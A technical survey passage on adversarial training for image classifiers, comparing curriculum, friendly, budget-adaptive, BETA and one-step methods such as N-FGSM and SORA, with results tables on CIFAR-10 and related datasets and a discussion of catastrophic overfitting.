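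According to the scaling law, with four times the computation it is best to roughly double both the number of parameters and the number of training images. If the network has to run with less computation after training, it can be half the optimal size and still reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation. With ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, each update takes about nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

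The best values for other training settings also change when data is plentiful. Wang and colleagues got the best robust accuracy with the largest minibatch they tested, 2,048 images, although earlier work without extra data had favoured 128. Raising β in TRADES above 5 lowered clean accuracy without further improving robustness.

More data has stopped helping when the best and last checkpoints are equally robust and a much larger pool of images raises robust accuracy by no more than the spread between training runs, which was about 0.12 points for a WRN-28-10. If robust accuracy is also similar on the training and validation images, the network is underfitting, and the next thing to try is longer training or a larger network. If robust accuracy still peaks early and then falls, the network is still overfitting and more images should help.

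## Changing the inner maximisation: attack strength, per-image budgets and attack goals

Mądry and colleagues wanted the attack in line 2 of the loop to be as strong as possible, because a network that withstands the worst perturbation withstands all the others. This is true of a finished network, but early in training a network may learn more from weaker attacks. Researchers have tried attacks that grow stronger during training, attacks that stop early, and perturbation budgets that differ from image to image. Several of these changes raise clean accuracy. Their effect on robust accuracy is smaller, and it is harder to judge because many of the experiments didn't use AutoAttack.

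### Starting with weak attacks

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) divided training into lessons. Lesson k uses PGD with k steps of size ε/k, so lesson 0 uses unaltered images and lesson 1 is FGSM. After each epoch, they measured the share of validation images that the network classified correctly under every attack used so far. When this share had not improved for ten epochs, they restored the best weights and moved to the next lesson. On CIFAR-10, the lessons went up to seven steps.

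The curriculum alone produced a less robust network than standard adversarial training. A DenseNet-161, a large convolutional network, had 41.40% accuracy under the worst of many attacks, compared with 46.18%. One problem was forgetting. On SVHN, a network had almost 100% accuracy under six-step PGD after lesson 7, but less than 10% during lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed attacks of every length used so far into each minibatch. The CIFAR-10 network then had 73.05% accuracy under attacks of up to seven steps, like those used in training, but only 1.20% under the full set, which included PGD with up to 100 steps.

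The published result of 69.27% also depended on rounding each pixel to four bits before classification. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which is one of the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that others had easily broken rounding on its own. They tested with PGD, an optimisation attack and black-box attacks, but they list no attack that replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. The 69.27% is therefore weak evidence for the curriculum.

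### Measuring how close an attack is to finished

The number of steps is a crude measure of an attack's strength, since extra steps can overshoot and some images need fewer than others. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure for each image, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If the attack has reached the point xᵏ from the clean image x, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ, then

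$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x'-x^k,\nabla L\rangle=\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_1-\langle x^k-x,\nabla L\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of two vectors. The first form estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved from xᵏ to the best point in the box and the gradient stayed the same. Under the same assumption, the largest possible rise from x is ε‖∇L‖₁, and subtracting the rise from x to xᵏ gives the second form.

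FOSC is never negative. It is zero if every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, or if the gradient itself is zero. A zero gradient doesn't prove that the attack has succeeded, because the gradient is also zero at a minimum of the loss. The loss is also flat on some networks with masked gradients, where FOSC can be zero before the attack has changed the image.

The two-pixel classifier shows how the value falls during an attack. With ε = 0.4 and steps of 0.1, each step lowers the score by 0.3:

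| Step | Image | Score | Loss | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.372 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.340 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.270 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.157 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.4 | 0.913 | 0 |

Wang, Ma and colleagues found that a small CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on perturbed images with lower FOSC values. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Strong attacks early in training therefore seemed unnecessary or even harmful.

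Their method, dynamic adversarial training, stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls to a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.5, falls steadily to zero by epoch 100, and stays there for the last 20 epochs. In the two-pixel example, the attack would stop after one step at the start of training, after three at epoch 60 (when the threshold is 0.2), and after all four from epoch 100 onwards.

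They also proved that training converges if every attack reaches a low enough FOSC. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the image, meaning it curves downwards everywhere in the box. Even the two-pixel classifier breaks this assumption, because its loss curves upwards, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### Friendly adversarial training

Friendly adversarial training stops the attack based on the network's prediction. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* defines a friendly example as the perturbed image with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by at least a set margin. In practice, PGD takes τ more steps after the network first misclassifies the image, or stops at the usual step limit if that comes first.

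In the table above, the network first makes a mistake at step 3. With τ = 0, the friendly attack stops at (0.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.1, while the full attack continues to (0.1, 0.6), where the score is −0.4. Robust error depends on whether any allowed perturbation fools the network, not how badly, so either image is enough to show an error.

On this single image, the friendly attack has no advantage over the full attack. After one update with a learning rate of 1, training on the friendly image raises the worst-case score from −0.4 to −0.232, while training on the full attack's image raises it to −0.178. The clean scores are almost equal, at 0.905 and 0.902.

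The argument for stopping the attack early depends on the other training images. Suppose one of them, from the opposite class, is at (0.1, 0.6). Training on the full attack would then assign two different labels to the same point. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this problem cross-over mixture. They found it in the features of a network's later layers, where full PGD mixed perturbed images from different classes, while the friendly attack mostly kept them apart.

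Raising τ above about 2 lowered clean accuracy further without making the network more robust. Early stopping also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when most images need only a few steps. The average number of steps rises as the network becomes more robust, so the attack gets stronger without a schedule.

A further benefit is that the training budget can be larger. Standard adversarial training broke down on CIFAR-10 when the training budget exceeded about 15/255, while friendly training with a small τ still worked. The published results below are for wide residual networks at a test budget of about 8/255:

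| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, trained at 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
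| Friendly TRADES, trained at 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

Dynamic training gains 2.9 points under PGD but only half a point under the margin attack. The curriculum loses 4.5 points under the margin attack and almost ten points of clean accuracy. Friendly training does best, raising clean accuracy by about two points with almost no loss of robustness.

However, the standard network in the first row is the weak baseline of Mądry and colleagues. The friendly network trained at 8/255 kept 45.31% accuracy under 100-step PGD, which is usually an easier test than AutoAttack. Half-and-half training, with almost the same clean accuracy, kept 44.81% under AutoAttack. The extra clean accuracy of friendly training may therefore only reflect the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

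Results under AutoAttack also suggest small gains. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists ATES, a closely related early-stopping method, at 86.84% clean accuracy and 50.72% under AutoAttack. Well-tuned standard adversarial training reaches nearly 52% on networks of the same size.

They also list friendly training at 53.51% under AutoAttack but 49.86% under 20-step PGD. These figures almost certainly come from different networks, since AutoAttack is the stronger test and should give the lower accuracy. The 53.51% fits the TRADES version of friendly training much better, and would put that version 0.43 points above the 53.08% that Croce and Hein measured for plain TRADES.

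### Budgets that vary by image

Other methods adjust the attack by changing the perturbation budget for each image. MMA sets the budget to the image's estimated margin. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, describe instance-adaptive adversarial training, which starts with as large a budget as possible for each image and adjusts it according to whether PGD finds a mistake. They note that this method's reported accuracy under PGD was lower than that of standard adversarial training. Customised adversarial training also grows each image's budget, and softens the label as the budget grows.

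These methods are designed to keep perturbed images near the decision boundary. Fakorede and colleagues instead give safe images budgets large enough to cause a substantial loss. With ε = 0.1, the attack raises the two-pixel image's loss by 0.103. If the clean score were 3 instead of 0.8, the same attack would raise it by only 0.016. They state a theorem that the attack always raises the loss more for images with a higher clean loss. This is true of a linear classifier with the logistic loss, but in a deep network the slope also varies from image to image, so it is only a tendency.

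One version of their method sets the budget from the same probability margin that MAIL uses, but measured on the clean image and written d:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha d}$$

For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they used α = 0.58. A confident correct prediction then gets a budget of about 14/255, and a confident mistake gets about 4.5/255. The two-pixel image has a margin of 0.380, so its budget rises from 0.1 to 0.125. A second version replaces d with a measure of how far the other class probabilities are from the correct one, and never reduces the budget below ε. Neither version needs a search, so both take less computation than MMA.

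Because large budgets can make training difficult, the first 80 of 110 epochs use 4/255 for every image. The results under AutoAttack are better than for most changes to the attack:

| Network and dataset | Standard | Budget set by margin |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47.95% | 49.96% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.92% | 54.16% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 45.94% | 49.73% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 17.91% | 19.75% |

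On the wide network, clean accuracy rose too, from 86.21% to 86.82%, and TRADES with the new budgets gained 1.3 points under AutoAttack. MMA scored 44.52% in the same tests.

The comparison leaves the cause uncertain because the new method changes three things at once: it begins with weak attacks, later uses a larger average budget, and varies the budget between images. A useful control would keep the 80 epochs of weak attacks and then give every image the same budget, equal to the average the method assigns. If this control also reached 54.16%, the formula would be unnecessary.

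### Learned attack settings and learned distributions

LAS-AT (Jia et al., 2022) replaces hand-made rules with a second network that chooses the attack's budget, step size and number of steps for each image. This network is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards settings that raise the classifier's loss and leave the classifier more robust after an update. This removes the need to design a schedule but adds another network to train, with its own settings to tune.

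Dong, Deng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, learn a whole distribution of perturbations for each image. Their concern was that an attack such as PGD may keep finding similar perturbations, even from random starting points. In the simplest version, each pixel's perturbation is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$$

where r is Gaussian noise, and the attack adjusts μ and σ for each pixel. The tanh function keeps δ inside the box. The attack maximises the average loss over samples from the distribution, plus λ times the distribution's entropy, which is higher when the samples are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single worst perturbation, because an average can't exceed the maximum, and the method would reduce to standard adversarial training.

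This version draws five samples at each of seven steps, so it takes roughly five times as long as PGD training. Two faster versions train a generator network that produces a distribution for any image.

Dong and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it survived all their white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the first version raised robust accuracy from 48.26% to 50.56% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Robust accuracy rose from 24.49% to 27.13% on CIFAR-100, and from 52.64% to 54.21% on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss. They didn't use AutoAttack, but their test was reasonably strong, since it reduced the feature scattering model's accuracy to 37.40%, close to the 36.64% that Croce and Hein found with AutoAttack. The gain over a better-tuned PGD baseline was only 0.8 points under 100-step PGD, which is small for five times the computation.

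### Choosing among several kinds of attack

A classifier may also have to withstand different kinds of change, such as blur, fog and perturbations under several norms. This threat model is wider than the l∞ box. Running every attack for each update takes far too long when there are many, so the trainer must choose how often to use each one.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown and changing payoffs. Their method fine-tunes an already robust network for ten epochs on 21 kinds of attack, using one for each update. It gives attack v the score

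$$e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

where N is the total number of updates so far and N_v is the number that used attack v. The reward R_v has two parts. The first is how fast the logarithm of the loss under attack v has been falling over its recent uses. The second gives v a share of the credit or blame for changes in the losses under the other attacks. The square root favours attacks that training has seldom used. After 200 updates it adds 1.03 to the score of an attack used ten times and 0.46 to that of one used fifty times. The method then picks each attack with a probability proportional to its score times a weight that reflects its importance to the user.

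The credit for other attacks matters because training on one kind of attack can reduce robustness to another. When the researchers fine-tuned a network on one attack at a time, training on norm-bounded perturbations helped against most other kinds of change, such as fog, but training on those changes usually reduced the network's robustness to norm-bounded perturbations.

The table gives weighted average robust accuracy over all 21 attacks, and training time averaged over CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100:

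| Choice of attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.41% | 55.91% | 2,387 s |
| All attacks, with conflicting gradients adjusted | 52.07% | 57.58% | 47,824 s |
| Bandit | 51.79% | 57.76% | 2,408 s |

The bandit method nearly matches or beats using all attacks in a twentieth of the time, but choosing attacks at random is just as fast. The bandit method beats random choice by 1.9 points on SVHN but by only 0.4 on CIFAR-10, which is about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, it was also 0.9 points less robust than random choice to perturbations under the three norms. Random choice is therefore the better method to try first.

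### When a higher loss does not mean a mistake

In all the methods so far, the attack maximises a loss such as cross-entropy, though some stop before reaching the maximum. Robey and colleagues object to this goal because a higher cross-entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier makes a mistake. They describe standard adversarial training as a zero-sum game, in which the attack maximises the same loss that the weight update minimises.

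With ten classes, a perturbation might leave the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The network still classifies the image correctly, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation might give the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, for a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first perturbation, even though only the second causes a misclassification.

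This can happen even with a linear classifier. In an example from Robey and colleagues, an image with two values, (0, −1), has the class scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), or (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the image by an l2 distance of 0.8:

| Attack goal | Perturbed image | Class scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.970 | Correct |
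| Margin | (0.566, −0.434) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.920 | Wrong |

Under the l∞ norm this conflict disappears, because each value has its own budget and the cross-entropy attack can move both values by 0.8. Other conflicts remain. For example, moving a pixel one way might raise a single rival just above the correct class, while moving it the other way raises eight rivals to just below it. With only two classes there is never a conflict, because lowering the correct class's score always raises the loss and shrinks the margin.

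Robey and colleagues therefore give the attack and the weight update different goals:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta^*),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here f_j is the score of class j. The attack maximises a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If the largest possible difference is positive, the perturbation causes a mistake, and if it is negative, no perturbation in the box does. The attack's new goal therefore corresponds exactly to misclassification, while the weight update still uses cross-entropy.

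Their attack, the best targeted attack (BETA), works as follows:

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. At every step, move each perturbation to widen the gap between its class and the correct one, then project it back inside the box.
3. After the last step, keep the perturbation with the largest gap.

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) updates the network's weights using that perturbation. A smoothed version uses the perturbations for all wrong classes and emphasises those with larger gaps.

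The clearest result concerns robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps, then measured accuracy under 40-step PGD at the best checkpoint and at the last. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on a separate validation set:

| Training | Clean, best | PGD, best | PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% |
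| MART | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% |
| BETA-AT | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% |

The three older methods lose between five and seven points by the end of training, while BETA-AT loses 0.2. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attack the wrong loss.

BETA also works well for evaluating robustness. On nine leading models, accuracy under 30 steps of BETA was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA took about a fifth of the time. However, 30 steps of AutoAttack's targeted attack did as well as BETA or slightly better on every model. BETA's advantage seems to come from attacking each wrong class separately, which AutoAttack already does.

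### The case for keeping the ordinary formulation

Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that using cross-entropy in the attack voids every guarantee of robustness. The ordinary min-max problem still minimises an upper bound on robust error. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.693. If the highest cross-entropy in the box is below 0.693, no perturbation in the box can cause a mistake. The new formulation has a tighter bound because it doesn't penalise a high loss where the network is right. In practice neither bound is certain, since both attacks search only part of the box.

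The ordinary formulation also has a simpler gradient. Because the attack and the weight update share one loss, Danskin's theorem allows the gradient to be computed with the worst perturbation held fixed. With two different losses, a change in the weights can move the chosen perturbation and so change the cross-entropy, which BETA-AT does not account for. This effect vanishes if the perturbation stays at a corner of the l∞ box, but it is not guaranteed to stay there.

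High loss and mistakes also seem to conflict only rarely in trained networks. On the standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, the cross-entropy attack and the targeted attack gave results less than half a point apart, so replacing the training attack can help only a little.

BETA-AT's results agree with this. At the best checkpoint, it was slightly less robust than standard adversarial training under 40-step PGD, and the two were nearly equal under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. The APGD figures should be treated with caution, because the last checkpoint of standard adversarial training had 42.62% accuracy under APGD, three points higher than under plain PGD. Doubling the attack steps in training raised BETA-AT's best accuracy under 40-step PGD to 49.20%, but lowered its clean accuracy to 82.11%.

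Wang, Pang and colleagues also eliminated robust overfitting without changing the attack goal, by adding 500,000 generated images. So a mismatched loss can't be the whole cause, though it may contribute when data is scarce.

The main practical objection to BETA-AT is the amount of computation. With ten classes, ten steps of BETA need 90 forward-backward passes, and the weight update brings the total to 91, compared with 11 for standard adversarial training. With 100 classes, the total is 991. Saving the best checkpoint avoids most of the damage from overfitting and requires only some validation images, so BETA-AT is worth trying mainly when there are few classes and no reliable way to choose a checkpoint.

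## Making the inner maximisation cheaper: one-step attacks and their sudden failure

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so the obvious way to reduce it is to take fewer attack steps. One-step attacks need less than a fifth of the computation of ten-step PGD (PGD-10), and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, networks trained with the best of them come within about two points of the robust accuracy of networks trained with PGD-10. But a network trained with a one-step attack can lose nearly all its robustness in a fraction of an epoch, while its accuracy under that attack goes up.

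### What each update costs

PGD-10 training needs eleven forward-backward passes per update. Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, needs only one. Each backward pass gives the gradient for the weights, which the method uses to update the network, and the gradient for the image, which it uses to update the perturbation. The method trains on each minibatch m times in a row so that the perturbation can build up over several steps. The next minibatch starts from the previous one's final perturbation. The drawback is that each perturbation was computed for slightly older weights.

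Wong and colleagues used FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS). It starts each pixel's perturbation at a random point inside the budget, takes one step of 10/255, and clips the result to 8/255. Each update takes two passes.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, ran free training with m = 8 for ten epochs, or 80 passes over the training set. Thirty epochs of one-step training take 60 passes, and thirty epochs of PGD-10 take 330.

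You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, timed the older methods on a single modern GPU. The accuracies are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Passes per update | Hours, ResNet-18 | Hours, wide ResNet | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 94.64% | 0.00% |
| Free | 1 | 0.30 | 2.15 | 75.99% | 41.38% |
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 0.86 | 5.02 | 84.32% | 43.34% |
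| PGD-10 | 11 | 2.34 | 24.24 | 81.53% | 48.33% |

The pass count predicts training time better for large networks. PGD-10 took nine times as long as ordinary training on the wide network but only four times as long on the ResNet-18, probably because fixed overhead such as loading images takes up a larger share of training time on a small network.

### How the failure looks in a training log

Wong and colleagues identified the failure now called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD falls towards zero. Clean accuracy often barely changes, so a log of only clean and FGSM accuracy seems to show an improvement. Robust overfitting is a different failure, in which robust test accuracy declines slowly, and it also affects multi-step training.

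In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 by Teymourian and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD stayed close until about batch 3,825, in the tenth epoch, and then diverged. Their FGSM-trained networks ended with an average accuracy of 0.01% under PGD-10, much like the network that Mądry and colleagues had tested.

A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Over three runs of FGSM-RS on a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 points. Those numbers fit one run at about 42% and two at zero, so the random seed determined whether the same method and settings produced a robust network.

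### Why a full step can miss the maximum

Suppose an attack moves an image a distance δ along the direction of its gradient, with ε = 0.1, and the loss along the way is

$$\ell(\delta)=400\,\delta\,(0.1-\delta)$$

At δ = 0 the slope is 40, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 0.1, where the loss is 0. The true maximum is 1, at δ = 0.05. A loss of 1 means that the correct class has a probability of 0.37, so a two-class network would misclassify the image there. But FGSM training uses only the end of the step, where the loss is 0, so the update has nothing to correct. PGD with steps of 0.025 reaches a loss of 0.75 after one step and 1 after two, where the slope is zero and the attack stops.

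Real networks show the same bump after a collapse. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM at other budgets. Its accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. Accuracy that rises with the budget is a sign of gradient masking, and under PGD the network's accuracy was below 0.2% at each of these budgets. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes instead of all those inside the box. Once the bump exists, FGSM produces perturbed images that are too easy to classify, and training on them can make the distortion worse.

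Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained an 18-layer residual network with FGSM-RS at 16/255 and examined individual layers before, during and after the collapse. The early layers changed first and most, and their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled. Lin and colleagues argue that the network learns shortcuts, tied to a few large weights, that protect it only against the one-step attack.

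Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers sharply lowered FGSM accuracy, which supports this account. However, PGD accuracy rose only to 2.65%, so removing the shortcuts recovered little real robustness. The proposed remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training, with the strongest weight perturbations in the early layers. It computes both perturbations from one backward pass, so it needs no extra passes.

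### GradAlign and N-FGSM

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the bump directly. It compares the loss gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η inside the box:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(f(x),y),\,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(f(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. In the one-dimensional example, a random point beyond 0.05 has a slope of the opposite sign, so it adds a penalty of 0.4 with the usual λ = 0.2, while a point before 0.05 adds none.

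Reducing this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of time and memory. You and Lee timed GradAlign at 3.02 hours on the ResNet-18, longer than the 2.34 hours for the PGD-10 training it was meant to replace. On the wide network, it saved only 14% of the training time.

N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, adds no forward or backward passes. It shifts each pixel by a random amount of up to 2ε, takes one step of size ε and doesn't clip the result to the ε budget. A pixel can therefore end up 24/255 from its original value when ε is 8/255.

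N-FGSM also casts doubt on an earlier explanation of why a random start helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the success of FGSM-RS to its smaller perturbations, since clipping reduces the average movement in the attack's direction to about 0.86ε. But N-FGSM moves pixels by a full ε on average and collapses less often. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the variety of the perturbations matters instead, because the network can't learn to resist just one size.

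### SORA chooses the step from the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack should go before the loss starts to fall. Write g for the gradient before a step of size α, p for its sign and g′ for the gradient after the step. If the loss is quadratic along the attack's direction, the best step is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

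The ratio r compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. In the example, a full step changes the slope from 40 to −40, so r = −1 and α* = 0.1/2 = 0.05, which is where the maximum lies. If r is 1 or more, the loss doesn't flatten out and SORA takes its largest allowed step.

Measuring r for each minibatch before attacking it would need an extra pass. SORA instead uses a running average of r from earlier minibatches, which adds almost no computation because the weight update already computes nearly everything needed for g′. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at 2ε. Each colour channel of each pixel then gets its own random step between 0 and α*. These changes make the rule only a heuristic. In the example, it would give a step of 0.01 instead of 0.05.

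At ε = 8/255, the cap applies whenever the average r is above about 0.68. On CIFAR-10, the average r was above this value almost from the start, so the curvature estimate hardly affected training and SORA amounted to a one-step attack with random step sizes.

### One comparison at 8/255

Teymourian and colleagues trained these methods under one protocol, with three runs each. PathMNIST contains small images of colon tissue in nine classes. All networks are 18-layer residual networks unless marked as wide, and every column except the first shows accuracy under AutoAttack:

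| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 77.53% | 42.23% | 44.28% | 19.54% | 31.62% |
| FGSM-RS | 82.61% | 42.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 82.40% | 42.49% | 43.63% | 20.67% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 45.26% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 44.96% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78% | 42.30% | 42.69% | 20.72% | 40.84% |
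| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 47.17% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, N-FGSM and SORA are equally robust, and both score 1 to 2.5 points below PGD-10. FGSM-RS avoids sudden failure in only one of the four settings.

The methods differ much more on PathMNIST. N-FGSM collapses there and SORA doesn't, but two-step PGD is five points more robust than SORA and needs only one more pass (three instead of two). SORA's lead over N-FGSM is also partly due to tuning, since the team used PathMNIST to choose the two settings that control SORA's response to curvature. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut SORA's PGD-10 accuracy there from 45.56% to 19.90%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD-10 accuracy from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10.

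In an ablation on PathMNIST, removing SORA's curvature-based step reduced PGD-10 accuracy to 17.23%, while removing its random step sizes reduced it by only 0.21 points. The second result fits poorly with the argument that variety prevents the collapse.

Results on larger images are mixed. In a single run on 100 ImageNet classes, SORA beat N-FGSM by three points under AutoAttack and almost eight on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet with a wide network, SORA was six points more accurate on clean images but 2.3 points less robust.

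### Larger budgets

One-step training becomes riskier as the budget grows, because a longer step can pass over a larger bump. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets. MultiGrad, which appears in the table, computes the gradient from three random starts and moves only the pixels on which all three agree. The figures are accuracies under PGD-10:

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
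|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGrad | 66.49% | 48.22% | 36.65% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% |
| SORA | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% |

MultiGrad shows no sign of failure at 12/255 but loses all its robustness at 16/255, so success at one perturbation budget is weak evidence of success at the next. At 16/255, N-FGSM's robust accuracy is about two points higher than SORA's, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 61.20% compared with 67.66%.

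In You and Lee's tests, FGSM-RS trailed PGD-10 under AutoAttack by 0.6 points at 4/255, by five points at 8/255 and by more than eleven at 16/255. These gaps may understate how far FGSM-RS falls behind, because You and Lee kept each run's best checkpoint, so a network that collapsed later could still score well.

### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

You and Lee keep the cheap attack and change the loss in line 3. Cross-entropy curves only so much as the logits change: the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives is at most ½. A Taylor expansion around the clean logits z therefore gives an upper bound on the loss at the perturbed logits z′:

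$$\mathrm{CE}(z',y)\;\le\;\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+(z'-z)\cdot\big(p(x)-y\big)+\tfrac14\lVert z'-z\rVert^2$$

The vector p(x) contains the clean probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Training minimises the right-hand side. The last term is the squared difference used in adversarial logit pairing, but the bound also has a middle term that grows when the logits move in a harmful direction.

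Suppose the score in the two-pixel example is one logit and the other logit is fixed at zero. When the score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the bound is 0.371 + 0.093 + 0.0225 = 0.487, close to the true loss of 0.474. If the score fell to −2.2, the bound would be 3.55, well above the true loss of 2.31. The bound is tight only when the perturbation changes the scores a little.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the bound used throughout training. FGSM-PGI, which has not come up so far, stores perturbations from earlier epochs and uses them as starting points:

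| Attack in training | Hours | AutoAttack, cross-entropy | AutoAttack, bound | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 0.86 | 43.34% | 38.48% | −13.19 |
| N-FGSM | 0.58 | 45.17% | 47.00% | −0.45 |
| GradAlign | 3.02 | 45.75% | 47.33% | −3.18 |
| FGSM-PGI | 0.89 | 48.41% | 48.35% | −1.03 |
| PGD-10 | 2.34 | 48.33% | 49.91% | −1.29 |

The hours are for training with cross-entropy, and the bound adds 0.12 to 0.3 hours. With the bound, N-FGSM comes within 1.4 points of the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD-10 training in less than a third of the time. FGSM-PGI matches PGD-10 even without the bound, though on a wide network its robust accuracy was 1.2 points lower and its clean accuracy 4.5 points lower. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little because no spread between runs is given.

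The bound hurts FGSM-RS badly. You and Lee suggest that it smooths the loss around misleading perturbations. A clean accuracy of only 71% might also mean that the best checkpoint came early in training, before a collapse.

The benefit shrinks as the perturbation budget grows, as expected, since the bound loosens. With PGD-10, it fell from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255. A second version of the method gradually returns from the bound to cross-entropy. With PGD-10, this version kept 0.7 points of the robust gain and raised clean accuracy by 1.25 points.

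### Attacking fewer images, or starting later

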